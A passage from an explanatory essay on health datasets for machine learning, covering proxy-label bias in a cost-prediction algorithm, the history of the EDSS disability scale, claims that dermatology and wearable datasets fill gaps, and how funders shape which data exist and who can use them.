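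Researchers are still working on the consequences. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) uses UK Biobank, a large British research collection, to study the delay before a disease appears as a code and how that delay hinders people who search health records for cases. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) links missing diagnoses to poor care and to the barriers vulnerable groups face in getting care. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes appears in the training data as a person without diabetes, and the model learns to repeat the error. If one group has more missed diagnoses than another, $s$ in the formula is lower for that group, and so are the risks the model assigns to its members.

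A label can also be accurate and still be the wrong quantity. Developers often use a *proxy label*, something in the records that stands in for what they care about. Suppose two groups of patients have equal need for care, measured in points. Each point of need leads to 1,000 dollars of spending in group A but only 700 in group B, where people have more trouble getting appointments. A hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost of at least 8,000 dollars. The need at which a patient qualifies is

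$$n_A = \frac{8000}{1000} = 8, \qquad n_B = \frac{8000}{700} \approx 11.4.$$

A patient with a need of 10 costs 10,000 dollars in group A and gets help, while a patient with the same need in group B costs 7,000 and is turned away. The model's cost predictions are correct, and more data would only make its prediction of the 7,000 more precise. Hiding the group from the model wouldn't help much either if its inputs include last year's bills, which differ between the groups in the same way.

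### The algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documents this in a commercial product used across the United States. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. The researchers had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically. Other patients above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

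At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

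The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict the following year's medical costs, and it did so well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars the following year and White patients 4,995. Someone checking for bias with the algorithm's own label would have found hardly any. But Black patients cost 1,801 dollars less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same predicted costs. All of these patients had insurance, and Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients.

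They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The second model was modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model. Changing the label also raised the share of Black patients far more than doctors' decisions did. The group doctors enrolled was 19.2% Black, where a random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and a choice by predicted health 26.9%.

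According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, which cut one measure of the bias by 86%.

The health measure in this study has an origin too. The researchers counted chronic conditions from diagnosis codes, and people who get less care have fewer chances of a diagnosis. If that applies more to Black patients, the true gap in health was probably larger than the one they reported. They did check laboratory results and blood pressure, and at the same score Black patients had worse hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. (Those results exist only for people whose doctors ordered the tests, of course.)

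The original purpose of the data made cost an easy label to choose, but it didn't force anyone to make that bad choice. Clinics submit claims to get paid, so cost is one of the things that claims record best, and a developer looking for a label will find it ready to use. The manufacturer also had its own reason to choose cost, because the programmes were partly meant to save money. When someone did look for a better label, the hospital's records could support one.

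### A disability scale with a history

Some measurements were designed for an older project, and that project's purpose still shapes every dataset that includes them. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, the most common measure of disability in multiple sclerosis (MS) is the Expanded Disability Status Scale (EDSS), which runs from 0, a normal neurological examination, to 10, death from MS. They write that the scale "was defined for men hospitalized for MS" in the US Army during the Second World War.

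Kurtzke (1983), the neurologist who invented the scale, gave a different account in *Rating neurologic impairment in multiple sclerosis*. He wrote that he had devised the original version, published in 1955, to find out whether isoniazid, then a new tuberculosis drug, worked against multiple sclerosis. Stafford (2016) adds in an obituary, *John F Kurtzke*, that Kurtzke was training at a veterans' hospital in the Bronx when he and his colleagues thought they had found a treatment. A larger trial with a placebo, using the same scale, showed that they hadn't. Data from the soldiers helped shape the expanded version of 1983. Kurtzke drew largely on some 2,000 examinations of 527 men from an Army series, followed for about 20 years, to show how scores were distributed and to justify splitting nearly every step in two.

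So Rostamzadeh and colleagues were right about the soldiers but mistaken about what the scale was for. This small mistake, in a paper about documenting health data, suggests that the origin of a measure can be hard to recover.

The scale's rules suit its original use in a drug trial, which needs signs that an examiner can verify. Kurtzke counted only those signs. "Symptoms are discarded", he wrote of the rating system in 1961, so a patient with exhausting fatigue but a normal examination scores 0. From the middle of the scale upwards, the score depends mostly on walking: about 500 metres without help or rest for a 4.0, 200 metres for a 5.0, and 100 metres with a cane or similar help for a 6.0. Kurtzke called some of these distances arbitrary. Loss of function in the arms adds to the score only in the most severe cases.

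A model trained to predict the EDSS learns to predict this examination. Even if its predictions were accurate, it would miss much of what matters to a patient who walks well but can no longer type. Training it with the mean squared error adds another problem, because that measure treats all half-steps as equal. The half-step from 1.0 to 1.5 means slight signs in more than one part of the nervous system instead of just one, with no disability either way, while the half-step from 6.5 to 7.0 means going from walking about 20 metres with two canes to needing a wheelchair. Kurtzke preferred to treat the scale as a ranking and count how many patients got better or worse, but someone who sees only a column of numbers headed "EDSS" might average them.

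### Could a full list of the contents replace the purpose?

One could object that what a model learns depends on a dataset's contents, not its purpose. A training algorithm receives only rows and columns, so two datasets that are identical in every cell produce the same model, whatever their creators intended. One database can also serve hundreds of tasks that nobody foresaw, so its original purpose can hardly determine what it is good for.

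In *Use and Abuse of Computer-Stored Medical Records*, Van der Lei (1991) proposed a "first law" of medical informatics: "data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected". Scott notes in *Applied Interdisciplinary Theory in Health Informatics* that others have questioned whether it still holds. Taken literally, the law would rule out nearly all machine learning with hospital records. It would also have prevented Obermeyer and colleagues from discovering the bias, since they used billing and care records for a different purpose from the ones the clinics and insurers had collected them for.

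The objection is right about the law, and partly right about the examples. A table of ages would have been enough to warn people against using the children's X-rays. Of the 37 deep learning papers that Roberts and colleagues reviewed in detail, 26 didn't report the demographics of their patient groups. Purpose affects the model only through how each patient got into the dataset, why staff took each measurement and how each label came about, so in principle a complete account of those things would make a statement of purpose unnecessary.

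But a list of contents isn't such an account. In the earlier example, 15 of the 60 tested patients with normal ECGs had the condition. If a research team had picked those 60 at random, 25% would be a fair estimate of the risk for everyone with a normal ECG. Doctors instead picked the patients they were worried about, and the real figure is 2%. The 60 rows could be identical in both cases, and so could any summary of them. The ratio in the formula depends on people who have no label, so analysing the labelled patients alone can't recover it.

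Adding the 940 untested patients to the dataset doesn't help much. Based on the records alone, the risk could be anywhere from 1.5% (15 in 1,000), if none of them has the condition, to 95.5%, if all of them do. To narrow the range, a user has to know what the testing was for, because that helps explain why the doctors tested some people and not others.

A statement of purpose is also useful when the list of contents is accurate but hard to interpret. One clinician told Rostamzadeh and colleagues that hospitals differ in whether they require a referral and whether they teach. If told that a set of X-rays came from a particular neonatal unit, the clinician said, "I know what that means, but most people don't". Any list of contents would name the unit, but the clinician could add which babies doctors send there and why.

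Knowing why data was collected also gives users some idea of how it will change. A list of contents describes the records only up to the day it was compiled. A user who knows that clinics entered the codes for payment can expect the codes to change when the payment rules change, as the depression diagnoses did, and can plan to recheck the model.

When a database is used for hundreds of tasks, the same records can be sound for one and misleading for another. Claims data predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but hospitals were misled when they treated those predictions as a measure of need. Users therefore need to know the data's original purpose so they can compare it with each new one.

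Most stated purposes are too brief to show how the reason for collecting the data affects what a model learns. MIMIC-III's stated purpose is research and development in electronic health records, which explains why the data was released but not why a nurse or doctor recorded any of it. "Patient care" would be an improvement, but it wouldn't have warned anyone about blood tests at 4 am. A useful answer has to include what prompted staff to make a record. For the ECG data, it would be enough to say that doctors ordered the confirming test only for patients they suspected of having the condition.

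## What does it mean to say that a health dataset fills a gap?

The claim that a health dataset fills a gap is partly a claim about all the other datasets, whereas creators can state a purpose without knowing about anyone else's data. A stated purpose such as "we wanted to help doctors recognise skin disease in children" can be true however many such collections exist, but the gap claim "no public collection covers children" is false if even one does. Readers can therefore check a gap claim if the creators said clearly what was missing.

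### Six kinds of gap

Existing health datasets can fall short in at least six ways, and each calls for a different figure.

| Gap | Example | Figure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Few patients with dark skin | Patients in each group |
| Condition | No cases of a tropical disease | Confirmed cases |
| Measurement type | Many MRI scans, little ultrasound | Patients with that measurement |
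| Label quality | Diagnoses that patients reported themselves | Share of labels confirmed by an expert or a test |
| Length of follow-up | A week of readings per person | Median time observed per person |
| Public access | Data that only the hospital's staff can use | Who can get the data, and on what terms |

A dataset can close one gap and leave another wide open. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset* contains 4,879 images. The cancer centre recruited patients evenly across the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which run from I for the palest skin to VI for the darkest. But there were only 64 patients, about 11 of each type, with an average of 76 images each. Photographs of one person tend to resemble each other, so they are worth less than the same number of photographs of different people. A standard approximation for the effective number of images is

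$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $m$ is the number per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between images of the same patient. If $\rho$ were 0.1, the 4,879 images would be worth about 570 independent ones, and if it were 0.5, about 126. The centre made the dataset to study how reliable skin tone labels are, and 64 people may be enough for that. Someone training a cancer detector would still be short of patients with dark skin.

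A dataset can close a population gap and still have poor labels. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023) notes that an ethnic group's share of a dataset can match the national census while its members are still more likely to have a wrong diagnosis.

### What makes a gap claim checkable

A claim that a dataset fills a gap is checkable if it rests on a survey of existing datasets detailed enough for a reader to notice an omission. The claim also has to name what is missing in terms someone could count, such as "patients under 18 with skin type V or VI" rather than "diversity", and give the new dataset's figure for it. The ASD-FEAT team's comparison with four earlier datasets comes close to meeting these conditions.

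The figures should count distinct cases. Fitzpatrick17k, a widely used set of skin photographs, nominally has 16,577 images, but *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) keeps only 11,394 after removing duplicates. Among the images that also have detailed annotations, the number showing light skin (types I and II) fell by 23%, from 1,524 to 1,176, while the number showing dark skin (types V and VI) fell by 43%, from 424 to 242. The original count therefore overstates the supply most, proportionally, for the group with the fewest images.

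### Skin images from West Africa and India

*eSkinHealth* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents 5,623 images from 1,639 cases in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. The researchers wanted to supply images of neglected tropical skin diseases, such as Buruli ulcer and yaws, because existing collections mostly come from places where these diseases are rare. As evidence, they include a table of 18 earlier datasets, none of which they place in Africa.

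The table leaves out an earlier dataset. *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,901 images of 1,653 patients from Madagascar, Guinea, Malawi and Tanzania. It includes 384 cases from Guinea, so eSkinHealth wasn't the first dataset to offer images from West Africa. Of those cases, 58 are scabies, which is a neglected tropical disease. eSkinHealth's claim about conditions holds up better, since PASSION concentrates on eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo, which are all common childhood problems.

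The figure of 47 diseases also needs some care. Wang and colleagues tested models on only the 24 largest classes, presumably because the others had too few images. The diagnoses look reliable, since two dermatologists assessed each remote case independently and a third settled disagreements. The captions and descriptive terms are less certain. An OpenAI model wrote them, and a dermatologist who checked a random tenth rated about 84% of those at least 3 out of 5 for accuracy.

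PASSION's introduction describes patients with skin types IV, V and VI, but 303 of the 986 images in its test set (31%) show type III, and only 88 show type VI. The dataset still has far more dark skin than most collections, but a developer who needs type VI should check the breakdown before downloading it.

Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues (2025), in *DermaCon-IN*, make the most careful survey of the three. They compare 13 earlier datasets, including PASSION, by disease range, type of image, location and annotation. They argue that public collections concentrate on skin cancer and pale skin, and neglect the infections that fill outpatient clinics in India. Their own dataset has 5,450 images from clinics in South India, with 245 diagnoses. (The preprint counts 3,002 patients; *DermaCon-IN* (2025), as published at the NeurIPS conference, has 2,993.)

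The claim about infections seems well supported, as fungal infections are among the largest groups in the data. The claim about skin tone is weaker. Madarkar and colleagues list types IV to VI among the dataset's contributions, but they summarise its actual distribution as "Fitzpatrick 3–4", which overlaps with that range only at type IV. The dataset also has few tumours. The team masked eyes and cropped faces to protect patients. Without the masking, they might not have been able to share the images and help fill the gap in access, but it makes the dataset less useful for diseases that appear mainly on the face.

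### Ten years of wearable data

Most of the largest collections of watch and phone data belong to companies or require a long application to access. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) set out to supply a large one that qualified researchers can simply download. Their dataset covers 11,894 people and more than 67 million hours, and comes from a Stanford heart study that recruited through an iPhone app. They call it the largest "broadly accessible" wearable health dataset.

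A table of 13 earlier datasets shows how much the claim to fill a gap depends on access. All of Us, a US research programme, has 264 million hours of wearable data from about 30,000 people, but researchers have to work inside its own platform. A private Apple study has 162,000 people. Among the earlier datasets that outsiders can download, the largest by number of participants had about 5,000 people for up to four months, so the claim about access holds. It also depended on participants' consent, because the new study holds data from 16,993 people but could release only the records of those who had agreed to wide sharing.

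Length of follow-up is harder to judge. The collection spans more than a decade, but the median participant contributed 8 days of data. The mean is about 237 days (2.82 million days divided by 11,894 people), so most of the data came from a minority who took part for much longer. About 13% of participants, or some 1,560 people, contributed for at least a year. That is still a lot of people for open wearable data, and it is a more useful measure of follow-up than the length of the collection period.

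The dataset leaves other gaps. Participants were 77.1% male and 82.4% white, and all owned an iPhone. They reported their own medical conditions, without dates of diagnosis, and Schuetz and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are a proxy for clinical truth.

### What the reviews find missing

Reviews of many datasets give a better idea of which gaps are real. The gap they find most consistently is geographic. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 249 competitions in which teams test algorithms on shared medical images. Of the 458 tasks, 70% used data from the United States, 1.3% from South America and 1.0% from Africa. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review of 110 MRI datasets that found none from low- and middle-income countries.

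*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 48 of the 192 datasets or patient groups used to test commercial eye-image tools came from low- and middle-income countries. China contributed 27 of these and India 15, so the other countries in that category supplied very few. A clinic in Malawi may therefore learn almost nothing from a claim that a dataset fills the gap for "low- and middle-income countries", even if the claim is accurate.

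Health datasets often lack information about who is in them. The same eye review found that ethnicity was reported for 21% of the datasets, and age and sex for about half. Reinke and colleagues found ages for 26% of tasks. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* found ethnicity for 12 of 24 datasets, and White participants frequently made up more than 80% of those samples. Poor reporting makes it difficult to survey older datasets to support a claim about a gap, since a creator can't show that a group is missing without knowing who is included.

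Some conditions and body parts have far more data than others. In *Project Imaging-X* (2026), a survey of more than 1,000 open imaging datasets, the brain and lungs supplied the most images before 2023, while feet, shoulders and forearms had few. Data on some brain conditions are also scarce. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (2025) counts only 455 people with psychiatric disorders and 319 with multiple sclerosis in the datasets it covers. *Towards equitable AI for women's health* reviews 87 data sources, at least 28 of them on women's cancers, and finds a shortage of data on other gynaecological conditions, pregnancy and menstruation.

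In mental health, the main problem is access. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 datasets, most with fewer than 200 participants. Its table lists 50 as private, 17 as available on application and 22 as public. Of the public ones, 15 are brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which reveal less about a person than a voice or a face. Only one of the 89 has recordings of counselling sessions suitable for training a model to respond as a therapist would, and it has 10 participants. Data that follow patients over time are scarce, as are data from Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, and data in Hindi, Arabic and Bengali.

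Surveys of datasets can also be wrong. Mandal and colleagues list one public dataset as having 44,450 participants, but it is a list of words rated for their association with anxiety, and 44,450 is the number of words. Someone who added up the participant counts would conclude that public data on anxiety were plentiful.

### Measuring novelty by computer

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, tried to measure whether new skin datasets add anything. They pooled 1,135,082 images from 29 public datasets and used neural networks to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images lie close together. For each year $t$ they computed

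$$\frac{\nu_t}{\nu_t^{\circ}},$$

where $\nu_t$ is the average distance between that year's new images and their nearest neighbours among older ones. The denominator $\nu_t^{\circ}$ is the same average for images drawn at random from the older pool. A ratio near 1 means that the new images are about as familiar as a reshuffle of the old ones. Despite rapid growth in the number of images, the ratio has settled near 1, apart from a jump in 2024 when one large release added images from whole-body photography.

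They also estimate that skin types V and VI make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of patients in a global baseline for dermatology visits, and that children make up 3.0% of the images, compared with 31.2% of those patients. Few of the images came with a skin type label, so a model inferred the skin type for nearly all of them. The exact skin type percentages are therefore uncertain, but an error large enough to close the gap seems unlikely.

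The novelty ratio is a limited test of gap claims because any kind of difference can raise it. Some of the sparsest regions of the map contain images unrelated to dermatology, and a small dataset can stand out because of how its makers took the photographs. A low score is more informative. Gröger and colleagues found several pairs of nearly identical datasets, and a creator whose "new" collection closely matched an existing one would need to explain what gap it filled.

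### Why almost any dataset can claim a gap

A paper about a dataset is easier to publish if the dataset is the first or largest of its kind, and the dataset's creators choose how to define that kind. If datasets are sorted by 10 regions, 50 conditions, 5 types of measurement and 3 age groups, there are 7,500 combinations. Even 1,000 datasets that each filled a different combination would leave 6,500 empty, so nearly every dataset is the first of its kind if the kind is defined narrowly enough. Creators can claim to be first without being dishonest, and Wang and colleagues may have just missed PASSION.

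Dataset creators can make a stronger case by showing that the gap does harm. Gottfrois and colleagues trained one model only on patients over 16 and another on the same number of images from patients of all ages. When tested on all ages, the first model had a balanced accuracy (the average across conditions) of 0.43 and the second had 0.68. This is good evidence that leaving out children worsens performance on this task, and it is more persuasive than the paper's description of the dataset as "the first of its kind".

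### The datasets nobody made

A datasheet describes a dataset that exists. If nobody has collected data on a disease, there is no creator to fill in the Motivation section, and someone could read every datasheet without learning that the data are missing. Whole groups may also be absent from datasets because their clinics have no electronic records, as Arora and colleagues note. Alderman and colleagues add that poorer places may not have the money or infrastructure to build datasets.

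Finding such gaps requires comparing the data with an outside measure, such as a count of people or patients, and the result depends on the measure chosen. Reinke and colleagues compared the competitions with how often US hospitals use each type of scan, and found that MRI appeared 4.4 times as often as expected and ultrasound only 0.16 times as often. In a country with few MRI scanners, the same competitions would look even less like ordinary practice. A review can show that data on a disease are missing without explaining why nobody paid to collect them.

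## Why ask who paid for a health dataset?

Whoever pays to create and maintain a health dataset may influence which diseases have data, how researchers collect and report the data, who may use them and on what terms, and whether the dataset stays available. The best evidence on this comes from medical research in general, especially drug trials, so much of it applies to datasets only by analogy.

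### Which diseases get data

Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are inherited diseases that repeatedly send people to hospital and shorten their lives. In the United States, about 90,000 people have sickle cell disease, most of them Black, and about 30,000 have cystic fibrosis, most of them white. Farooq, Mogayzel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of US Federal and Foundation Funding of Research*, added up what the NIH and the main charities spent on each disease between 2008 and 2017.

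| | Sickle cell disease | Cystic fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| NIH funding per year | $76.3 million | $84.2 million |
| NIH funding per patient per year | $812 | $2,807 |
| Charity spending per year | $9.1 million | $231 million |
| Charity spending per patient per year | $102 | $7,690 |
| Research papers per year, 2008–2018 | 926 | 1,594 |
| New drugs approved, 2008–2018 | 1 | 4 |

The NIH spent similar totals on cystic fibrosis and sickle cell disease, even though three times as many people have sickle cell disease. Charities account for most of the difference in total spending. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation invests in early drug development. In 2014 it sold its royalties on one of the resulting drugs for $3.3 billion and put the money back into research and care. Sickle cell charities have nothing comparable. In 2008 the NIH spent 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis as on sickle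 cell disease, and by 2017 this had fallen to 2.6 times. Over the same period, the ratio for charity money rose from 58 to 109.

The comparison has limits. The charity figures come from tax returns and seem to cover the charities' spending in general, not only research. Research output also doesn't rise in proportion to funding. Cystic fibrosis had about 3.7 times as much money in total but only 1.7 times as many papers, and the two diseases had similar numbers of clinical trials.

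The difference extends to data, though. Cystic fibrosis has national patient registries, which specialists use to compare clinics and improve care. For sickle cell disease, the most recent survival studies covered only adults treated at a single centre of excellence. The average life span in those studies was 58 years, compared with 46 for cystic fibrosis, and Farooq and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative sample may partly explain the gap. A survival model trained on such patients would probably overestimate survival for those treated elsewhere.

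Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite several studies as evidence that research on women's health gets too little money and attention, but they give no figures. A lack of money and attention could explain the shortage of data, described earlier, on pregnancy, menstruation and most gynaecological conditions. The shortage could also have other causes, such as trials that exclude pregnant women.

If hundreds of datasheets listed grant numbers, someone could work out which funders pay for data on which diseases, much as Farooq and colleagues did for research as a whole.

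### What sponsors do to research

Rostamzadeh and colleagues mention tobacco companies' funding of lung cancer research as a historical reason to ask who paid for a dataset. In 1954, soon after several studies had linked smoking to the disease, American cigarette makers set up a joint committee to fund research on tobacco and health. A sponsor in that position can benefit without anyone falsifying results, by paying for sound studies of other possible causes, such as heredity or air pollution. A reader who checks each study may find nothing wrong. A dataset built for such a study might record family history in detail but include little about smoking.

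Researchers have measured the influence of sponsors most thoroughly in trials of drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, 63 or 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

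The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that standard tools for judging a study's risk of bias can't explain the difference.

The cause may lie in choices that those tools don't cover well. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion document to a guideline on reporting randomised trials, gives as examples which treatment the researchers chose as a comparison, which patients they admitted and which results they reported. For instance, a new drug will look better against a weak dose of a competing drug than against a full dose, however carefully the researchers run the trial.

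Sponsors often handle the data themselves. In *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009. They found only one in which academic authors entered the data into the study database without the sponsor or a contractor taking part. Even if nobody distorted the data, anyone who reuses these records relies on the sponsor's staff or contractors for decisions about unclear or missing values.

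The pattern also appears in nutrition research. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study than when no company had. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the 19 that had mixed funding or no industry funding.

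### Would a sponsor affect a dataset in the same way?

All of these figures come from studies that tested a product or a food. A dataset released for general use has no result that could favour its sponsor, so a ratio of 1.27 does not directly apply to it. The risk is clearer when someone uses the dataset to test a model or device that the sponsor sells.

Suppose a watch detects an irregular heartbeat correctly in 95% of wearers with light skin and 80% of wearers with dark skin. If $d$ is the share of people in the test set with dark skin, the overall accuracy is

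$$0.95\,(1-d) + 0.80\,d.$$

With 5% of people in the test set having dark skin, the accuracy is about 94%. With 30%, it is about 91%. A manufacturer that paid for the dataset and recruited from its own customers might end up with the first figure without wanting to mislead anyone, and every record in the dataset could be correct. (The numbers are invented.)

In this case, a breakdown by skin tone would be a more precise warning than the sponsor's name. The name is more useful when the breakdown is missing or when nobody thought to record the relevant characteristic. It gives users a reason to ask whether the people in the dataset resemble the sponsor's customers.

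Researchers could measure such effects directly by sorting datasets by funder and checking whether companies' products score better on data that the companies paid for. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* points out that most trial reports declare their funding, which lets analysts group trials by funding and compare the results. The Cochrane review drew on more than 8,000 trials in this way. Nobody can make the same comparison across datasets whose funders are unknown, which is a good reason to ask about funding even if few users ever act on the answer.

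### Who may use the data

A sponsor that owns data can keep them to itself. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials, and only 5 are in the category of data available to others. The other 404 aren't necessarily closed, because their category includes both trials that offered no access and trials that offered it in some other way. Still, other researchers could rarely expect to simply obtain the data from these influential trials.

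A funder can also pay to make data openly available. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) are large household surveys on topics such as births, child deaths, HIV and malaria. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, they have taken place in over 90 low- and middle-income countries, roughly every five years. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was the main funder, and the American company ICF ran the programme. The Institute of Tropical Medicine's *When health data go dark* counts 452 surveys since 1984 and nearly 2,000 datasets, all free to researchers anywhere. More than 6,000 peer-reviewed papers have used them.

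Governments use the surveys too. Tanzania's health strategy calls household surveys "the most important source to track national progress in health status". In a country where many births and deaths go unrecorded, a health ministry may have no other way to find out whether fewer children are dying.

### What happens when the funder leaves

USAID's support for the surveys ended in February 2025. Jerving (2026) reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that the Trump administration terminated a $236.8 million contract with ICF that was due to run from 2024 to 2029. The termination halted more than two dozen active surveys.

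The Gates Foundation provided a three-year emergency grant in July 2025. The DHS Program says the grant focuses on maintaining the website, keeping the data free, adding new datasets and completing some of the surveys. Other donors and some host countries are paying to finish selected surveys.

By 2026 the programme had partly recovered. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* reports that 15 surveys were under way and that six new datasets had come out in the previous six months. But the programme was narrower than before 2025, and its funding was slowing. In May 2026 ICF issued a public request for information from possible partners. Countries that had never relied on USAID money continued without interruption, while some others were still looking for support. This is fairly good evidence that surveys stopped because they lost their funder, not because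 of some wider problem with household surveys.

Two groups of funders support each survey dataset. Countries and donors such as the World Bank and UNICEF pay for individual surveys. The Gates Foundation and a few others pay for the shared platform, which includes technical standards, quality checks and the system for distributing data. If a datasheet for one country's survey named only the donors who paid for the interviews, its users wouldn't learn that their access depends on a different grant, due to end in 2028.

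The datasheet's funding question covers only the creation of a dataset. Healthsheet has a separate question about who will support, host and maintain the dataset, but not about who will pay them. In the completed Healthsheet for MIMIC-III, the answer is the MIT laboratory that created the database, along with the laboratory's collaborators. The last grant listed under funding ended in 2018, four years before the Healthsheet appeared. The laboratory was still maintaining the database and had released a successor, so it evidently had money from somewhere. A hospital planning to rely on such a database for ten years would want to know where that money came from and when it might run out.

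### Finding out who paid

Rostamzadeh and colleagues found the funders of MIMIC-III and MSOAC on official websites or in online presentations, but could only assume that Roche had paid for Floodlight, the smartphone tests for multiple sclerosis. Three datasets are too few to show how often funders are hard to identify. The Floodlight case matters because Roche, the likely funder, sells the multiple sclerosis drug ocrelizumab and so has a commercial interest in how people measure the disease. A measure that picks up small improvements in walking or hand movement could make a drug look more effective than a cruder one would. This doesn't mean anything is wrong with Floodlight. If Roche did pay for it, the company may simply have wanted a better test than the disability scale that neurologists use in the clinic. But a user comparing the app's results with clinical examinations would want to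 know who funded it.

A user also can't treat a missing answer as a sign of independence. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, then repeated its analysis without the reviews that named no funder, because industry might have paid for some of them. In 13 of the 31 reviews, authors had undisclosed financial conflicts of interest. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that a dataset's owners should confirm whatever outsiders write about it. This would settle the question for Floodlight if the owners answered honestly.

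### Does the funder's name help anyone interpret the data?

The sickle cell objection to asking about a research team's demographics also applies to asking about funders. If the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation paid for a set of lung function tests, that explains the choice of disease, but the patients' lung function would have been the same if the NIH had paid.

This objection is good when the funder's only influence was to choose the disease. It would always be good if creators described all their other decisions, because users could then judge those decisions directly, but in practice nobody describes everything. Cochrane's finding suggests that even trained reviewers with a standard checklist miss whatever makes sponsored trials more favourable. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* lists things that readers of a published trial can rarely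 see, such as data the sponsor withheld, unfavourable trials it never published, and papers drafted by uncredited writers. If these are more common when a company pays, readers can learn something from the funder's name that they can't learn from the methods section. For a dataset, the hidden part might be a hospital that the team dropped or a measurement it decided not to release.

It is much harder to say how far a reader should adjust. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial gives a favourable result for 90% of the drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. The chance that a drug works, given a favourable result, is

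$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

Half of these trials have favourable results. At Cochrane's ratio, 63.5% of industry trials would. This could happen in at least two ways. Companies might run trials that make ineffective drugs look good, or they might be better at choosing which drugs to test.

| | Drugs that work | Favourable results for drugs that work | Favourable results for drugs that don't | Chance that a drug with a favourable result works |
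|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trials | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Industry trials, if they flatter bad drugs | 50% | 90% | 37% | 71% |
| Industry trials, if companies choose better drugs | 67% | 90% | 10% | 95% |

The same ratio of 1.27 could justify trusting a sponsored result less or trusting it more. Cochrane attributes the difference to bias. The gap between sponsored studies' results and their conclusions supports that view, because sponsors choosing better drugs wouldn't explain it. Both explanations could still be partly right. A dataset user has less to go on than a doctor reading about a trial, because there is no figure like 1.27 for datasets. It is probably better to treat the funder's name as a reason to look harder at particular features of a dataset than to trust the whole dataset less by some fixed amount.

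### How doctors and reviewers read funding statements

A funding statement could also lead readers to dismiss good research. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested this with 269 American internists, who specialise in adult medicine. Each read summaries of three made-up drug trials. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether its summary named no funder, the NIH, or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

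According to NEJM Clinician, the physicians were good at telling strong methods from weak ones. But if a company had funded a trial, they were less likely to consider it rigorous, trust its results or prescribe the drug. They had the most confidence in NIH-funded trials. The experiment can't separate the effect of company funding from that of the lead author's financial ties, because the two always appeared together.

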